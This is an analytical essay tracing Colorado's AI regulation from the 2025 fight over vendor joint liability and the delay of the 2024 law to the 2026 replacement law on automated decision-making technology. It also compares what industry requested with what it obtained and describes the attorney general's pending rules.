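Colorado's usual rule makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages. If a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and found the vendor 30% at fault and the employer 70%, the vendor would owe $30,000. This assumes that the vendor is liable at all, which is uncertain under laws written mainly for employers. SB 25B-004 set the usual rule aside and made the two "jointly and severally liable," so the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from either. If the employer were bankrupt, the vendor would have to cover the employer's $70,000 too. Joint liability applied to any violation of law that the use of the system had "facilitated," not just discrimination.

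The vendor could escape this shared liability if it proved that the employer had misused the software, that the vendor had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically prohibited it. This defense did not apply if the customer had used the software as intended, however carefully the vendor had tested it.

The industry regarded this exposure as unacceptable, according to Simon in *Colorado's AI Act*. No statement by Morris Saunders on joint liability has turned up, but opponents could argue that a vendor doesn't choose the applicants, set the cutoff or make the hires. They could also argue that applicants would tend to pursue whichever company had more money, and that a careful vendor could end up paying for a careless customer's decisions, which it never saw.

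The sponsors based their case on developers' control over the product. Titone told MultiState that developers "really have the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does." An employer usually can't inspect the software it buys, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether the software's ranking or the recruiter caused the harm. Joint liability would spare the applicant from having to find out, and it would give vendors a reason to test their products and choose their customers carefully. The officials' June 2024 statement had also promised to shift the law's focus toward developers.

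Both arguments are reasonable, but for different cases. Making the vendor pay makes sense if the ranking itself is biased, because the vendor is best placed to find the fault, but much less sense if the employer tells its recruiters to ignore older applicants. The misuse exception separated these cases imperfectly, since the vendor had to prove the misuse, but without the exception the vendor could have had to pay in both.

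The ACLU of Colorado called a competing proposal, apparently HB 25B-1008, the "Big Tech Immunity Act" in *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination*. If it meant that bill, the name was misleading, because the bill would have made developers answerable under the anti-discrimination act for some uses of their systems, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary.

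On Sunday, August 24, leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal with consumer advocates and some of the technology industry. Rodriguez had given up the list of twenty characteristics and offered to delay the law by three months, according to Simon. But during the Senate debate he removed the protections for developers from the liability rule. The deal fell apart by Monday morning, mainly over liability. Rodriguez withdrew the provision but could not revive the deal. He blamed "big tech" and said that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together. It is unclear whether the Colorado Technology Association ever accepted the deal.

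### The argument for delay

That Monday, Rodriguez replaced all the text of SB 25B-004 with a new start date for the 2024 law, June 30, 2026. HB 25B-1008, which a House committee had already reduced to a delay until October 2026, never reached a final House vote. Morris Saunders welcomed the extra time in a written statement quoted in The Colorado Sun (2025). She said it would allow work on "practical solutions that strengthen consumer trust, safeguard jobs, and preserve Colorado's competitiveness," but did not say what those solutions were.

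The legislative schedule supports her case for a short delay. The next regular session would open on January 14, 2026, only 18 days before the old start date, and legislators could hardly rewrite the law in that time. They had first seen SB 25-318 nine days before adjournment, and the Sunshine Act draft came out two days before the special session. But the two sides had already negotiated through the task force and for months afterward without settling their main disputes, so lack of time was clearly not the only obstacle.

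Carter based his case on cost. Wilson reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* that Aurora Public Schools, on whose board Carter sat, had warned him that complying with the 2024 law would cost $1.5 million. Without a breakdown, it is impossible to tell how much of this was a one-time expense or which duties caused it. A delay would only postpone the expense unless legislators then relaxed the requirements, or staff could do the work more cheaply in the summer, as Carter suggested.

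Titone thought that a distant deadline would remove the pressure to compromise. She proposed May 2026 instead of October, which would still have allowed for a regular session, but the proposal failed 3–8. She said that negotiators given too much slack "cut the rope and run away." In May she had predicted that companies with more time would try to repeal the law. When the August bill was reduced to a delay, she took her name off it and refused to support "kicking the can down the road."

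Her prediction was fairly accurate, since the legislature repealed the law six weeks before the new date. But it also passed a replacement, which gives some support to Morris Saunders's claim that more time could produce a solution. Neither the association's statement nor Carter's figure accounted for the delay's effect on applicants and borrowers, who would go five more months without the notices and appeals that the law provided for.

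The bill passed the Senate 29–3 and the House 48–14 and went to Polis on August 26. Titone told colleagues that large technology companies "do not want compromise, they do not want any liability," according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Senator Julie Gonzales, who voted for the delay, said senators had "witnessed the stunning brunt of AI leverage." Simon cited a count by Axios Denver of more than 100 companies and organizations that had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill. The count shows how much interest the bill attracted but not how much opposition, because it does not separate those who wanted a weaker bill from those who wanted a stronger one.

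Simon still denied that the industry had won. Its lobbying had delayed the law by what he called four months (February 1 to June 30 is almost five), when Rodriguez had already offered three, and every duty in the law had survived. He also wrongly expected the new deadline to make wholesale changes "practically impossible."

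## The 2026 replacement law and how far it met the objections

The delay gave legislators one more regular session to replace the 2024 law, and Governor Polis restarted the negotiations in private before it began. On October 13, 2025, he convened the AI Policy Working Group, with 19 voting members, two non-voting members and a professional facilitator. According to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025), the group had no legislators or lobbyists, and only five members came from the 26-member task force of 2024. It did include two heads of trade associations, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber and Morris Saunders, who had both served on the task force.

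### The framework of March 2026

The working group went through eleven drafts, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players*. On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously on a framework. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes its main terms. Companies would tell people when software was influencing an important decision about them, explain its role if the decision went against them, and offer human review where "commercially reasonable." Developers and deployers would be liable for discrimination in proportion to their fault and would have 90 days to cure a violation without a civil penalty. Consumers would get no new right to sue.

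The vote was unanimous, but some members had reservations. The Colorado Technology Association said it had voted to advance the framework based on "targeted revisions," according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), which did not describe the revisions. Morris Saunders said she looked forward to "seeing this progress reflected in the forthcoming legislation." Representative Titone said members had attached "many caveats" to their yes votes. The association's March endorsement therefore covered only the framework, since no one had yet introduced a bill.

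### Her support for SB 26-189

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the bill on May 1. Morris Saunders testified for it on May 5, exactly a year after she had testified against SB 25-318. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists her and Annette Quintana as supporting the bill for the association, but does not record what they said.

Some of her allies still wanted changes. According to the official record, Furman asked for amendments, although Axios reported that the Chamber supported the bill. TechNet's Andrew Wood warned that explanations to consumers could expose proprietary information, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network, another technology group, objected that the opportunity to cure would expire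 after three years.

In a written statement after the bill passed, Morris Saunders called it "a compromise" and "a more balanced path forward," as KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reported. She said it was more workable for startups, small businesses and employers, but did not say which provisions made it so. Kim Brown Wilmsen, who chaired the association's board, was a little more specific in The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*, saying that the bill better reflected the difference between developers and deployers and that it "focuses on consequential decisions." Her second reason does not really distinguish the bill from the 2024 law, whose main duties also applied only to consequential decisions.

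The legislature passed the bill eleven days after its introduction, by 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, and Polis signed it on May 14. In 2024 the association had called a 28-day process "rushed." Comparing the two timelines is a little unfair, because Polis had released the working group's draft six weeks before the bill appeared. But the association had helped negotiate that draft in meetings that most of the public could not attend.

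### What the new law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces "high-risk AI systems" with automated decision-making technology (ADMT). ADMT processes personal data and uses computation to produce a score, ranking or other output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition does not require the software to "infer" anything. A simple program that discards every application without a degree might have fallen outside the 2024 law, but it could count as ADMT. The new definition is broader in this respect than the old one, which the association had feared would cover all software.

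Most of the narrowing comes from the "materially influence" test. The law's duties apply only if the output is more than a minor factor in a consequential decision and affects its outcome. Under the 2024 law, the output only had to be capable of altering the outcome. In the hiring example, the software clearly meets the new test, because recruiters used its ranking to choose which 100 of the 1,000 applicants to keep. If the recruiters had read every application and ignored the ranking, the law would not apply. The defenders worried that companies would decide for themselves that they were exempt from New York City's hiring law. The same worry applies here, because applicants can't see whether recruiters used the ranking.

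The act excludes tools that only summarize or organize information for a human, unless they produce a ranking or score that materially influences the decision. It therefore covers résumé software that ranks or scores applicants in this way, which the business groups' exclusion for "preparatory" tasks might have exempted. But the new list of covered decisions leaves out legal services, and its employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. The act also exempts most health-care organizations covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

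### The hiring example under the new law

The vendor would have to tell the employer what the software is for, which uses it knows are harmful, what categories of data it used for training and what limitations and risks it knows about. It would also have to supply instructions for monitoring and human review, and tell the employer about material updates. It would no longer have to explain how it had tested for bias. A vendor that had never checked whether its software marked down résumés with long gaps would not have to disclose that risk, because the duty covers only known risks.

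The employer could notify all 1,000 applicants with one prominent notice on the application page. Within 30 days of the decision, it would have to send each of the 900 rejected applicants a letter describing, in plain language, the decision and the software's role in it. The letter would also have to explain how applicants can exercise their rights and request details such as the software's name and the sources of the personal data it used. The new law drops the 2024 requirement to give the principal reasons for each rejection, so the 900 letters could be nearly identical unless the attorney general's rules require more.

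If the software failed to read an applicant's degree, the applicant could ask for the data, correct it and request a human review. The act does not require the employer to correct a score or prediction, so the review matters more than the correction. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, which here presumably includes the résumé itself, and must not default to the software's output.

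The employer has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," a phrase the act does not define. Refusing 45 requests would be hard to justify, since reviewing them would take about three days. With 450 requests, the employer could argue that nearly six weeks of work was unreasonable. It is unclear whether it could then refuse everyone, review only some applications or spend less time on each one.

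The new law has no exemption for small businesses, so an employer with 40 people would have to provide the same notices, letters and reviews as a larger one. Small businesses lose less than it might seem, because the old exemption mostly spared them internal paperwork that the new law no longer requires of anyone. They do, however, have to keep compliance records for three years.

### Liability and the chance to cure

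The act says that developers as well as deployers may be liable under existing anti-discrimination laws, and divides fault between them. A vendor found 30% at fault would owe 30% of the damages, and would not have to cover a bankrupt employer's share unless existing law already allowed that. The vendor owes nothing under this section if the employer used the software in a way the vendor had not intended, marketed or contracted for.

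The law's liability rules largely gave developers what they had fought for in August 2025, when joint liability helped sink a deal. Consumers also gained something, because the law removes much of the doubt about whether an applicant can hold a software vendor responsible under laws written mainly for employers. It also voids contract terms that would make an employer pay for a vendor's discrimination or a vendor pay for an employer's.

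Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If the employer forgot to send its 900 letters, the attorney general would normally have to give it notice and 60 days to send them before suing. The attorney general can skip this step if they consider a cure impossible or can show that the violation was knowing or repeated. The act does not specify whether 900 letters forgotten on the same day are one lapse or 900 repeated violations. The difference could be expensive, because the maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

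### What industry asked for and what it got

Most of the requests below come from the December 2024 proposals by the association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber. The position on joint liability is the wider industry's from August 2025, because the association has no known statement on that point.

| Issue | Request | Result in the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exclude "preparatory" tools | Excludes tools that only organize information, but covers influential rankings and scores |
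| Lenders | Exempt creditors under the federal credit law | Accepts a federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements |
| Developers' disclosures | Limit them to known risks | Limited to known risks |
| Duty of care | Treat compliance with the act as meeting it | No duty of care |
| Impact assessments | At most one a year | None required |
| Reporting discrimination | Information for the attorney general only on request | No duty to report |
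| Appeals | Replace them with reports to the attorney general | Human review where commercially reasonable |
| Time to cure | 90 days | 60 days with exceptions, until 2030 |
| Liability | No joint liability | Liability according to fault |
| Secrecy | Protect "confidential or proprietary" information | Protects trade secrets and legally protected information |
| Attorney general's rules | Limit rule-making | Requires some rules and allows others |
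| Start date | February 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Industry did best on the duties that companies carry out internally. In December 2024 the three groups had proposed reducing the assessments and softening the duty of care, and the new law abolished both. The groups may have wanted abolition all along but asked for what seemed achievable.

The industry gained much less on the provisions that affect applicants directly. The association's sharpest complaint about the 2024 law was that people could appeal a decision "simply because it was adverse," and an adverse decision is still all an applicant needs to request a human review. The wording on commercial reasonableness limits the employer's workload but doesn't require applicants to suspect or prove discrimination.

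The biggest loss for consumers is that the act no longer requires anyone to check whether the ranking discriminates. Robert Lindgren of the Colorado AFL-CIO objected at the May 5 hearing that workers would have less protection without risk analyses and impact assessments. A rejected applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, but may find it harder to get evidence if neither company has checked for discrimination.

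Morris Saunders had also objected in 2025 that Colorado was the only state with such a law. That will be less true in January, when California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules also cover hiring, lending, housing, education and health care, but they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and to software that substantially replaces human decision-making, so Colorado's law still covers more companies and more tools.

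### Money, compromise and federal pressure

Rodriguez, who had sponsored both laws, blamed the retreat on "massive amounts of money" from technology companies. Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, quoted him telling the committee that the spending could have built a new wing of the Capitol. He complained that the bill had been "whittled down to no testing, no requirements." He was right about testing, but the bill still required notices, human reviews, and an opportunity to correct data, which he had named as a priority in March.

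Members of the working group described a negotiation. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, an advocacy group, said "tradeoffs and concessions were made on all sides," and Furman credited having "the right people in the room." Their account fits the mixed results in the table better than the idea that the law was simply bought. But it does not refute Rodriguez, because lobbying had helped to block the earlier bills, and consumer groups were bargaining with a governor who had disliked the 2024 law from the start. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO told a House committee that the bill "may be the best we can do right now," which sounds like a concession from a weak position.

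In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that targeted Colorado's 2024 law as "excessive State regulation," according to Mondaq (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case. xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Attorney General Weiser agreed that month to suspend enforcement.

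The lawsuit can't have produced the framework, because the working group had finished it in March and the legislature changed it only slightly. The executive order came early enough to influence the negotiators, and Rodriguez described the bill as a response to the Trump administration's direction. The suspension probably made passage easier, because the 2024 law would no longer have taken effect promptly if the bill had failed. But Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised to narrow that law in June 2024, long before this federal action.

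Business leaders also cited Palantir, a software company that announced in February 2026 that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Sum & Substance attributed the move to the 2024 law in its report on the May hearing, but quoted nobody from the company. The timing alone is weak evidence that the law caused the move, especially since the law had never taken effect.

### The unfinished rules

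The new law leaves several of its hardest questions to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027. He may also define "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is a very small budget for policing deployers, a task that had already worried Weiser in 2025.

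Weiser released draft rules on August 11. They extended obligations to "midstream developers" and set detailed standards for material influence and human review, according to Byte Back (2026). A revised draft followed on October 6, almost two weeks after the date scheduled in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

At the hearing on October 26 and in written comments, business groups asked for more time and narrower rules. Crenshaw, representing the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, proposed that duties begin at least twelve months after the rules' final publication, or that the state phase them in. He also asked for an analysis of compliance costs, a narrower presumption of material influence, and a rule that isolated errors would not count as "repeated" violations. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy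 group Fairplay urged stronger rules.

Weiser's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind future decisions. His concern was reasonable because term limits force Weiser out of office in January, within days of the law taking effect.

No final rules had been reported by early December. Morris Saunders said in May that the association would "remain engaged" to make the rules "clear, practical, and responsive" (Duball, 2026, *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*). Whether the association filed its own comments is unconfirmed.
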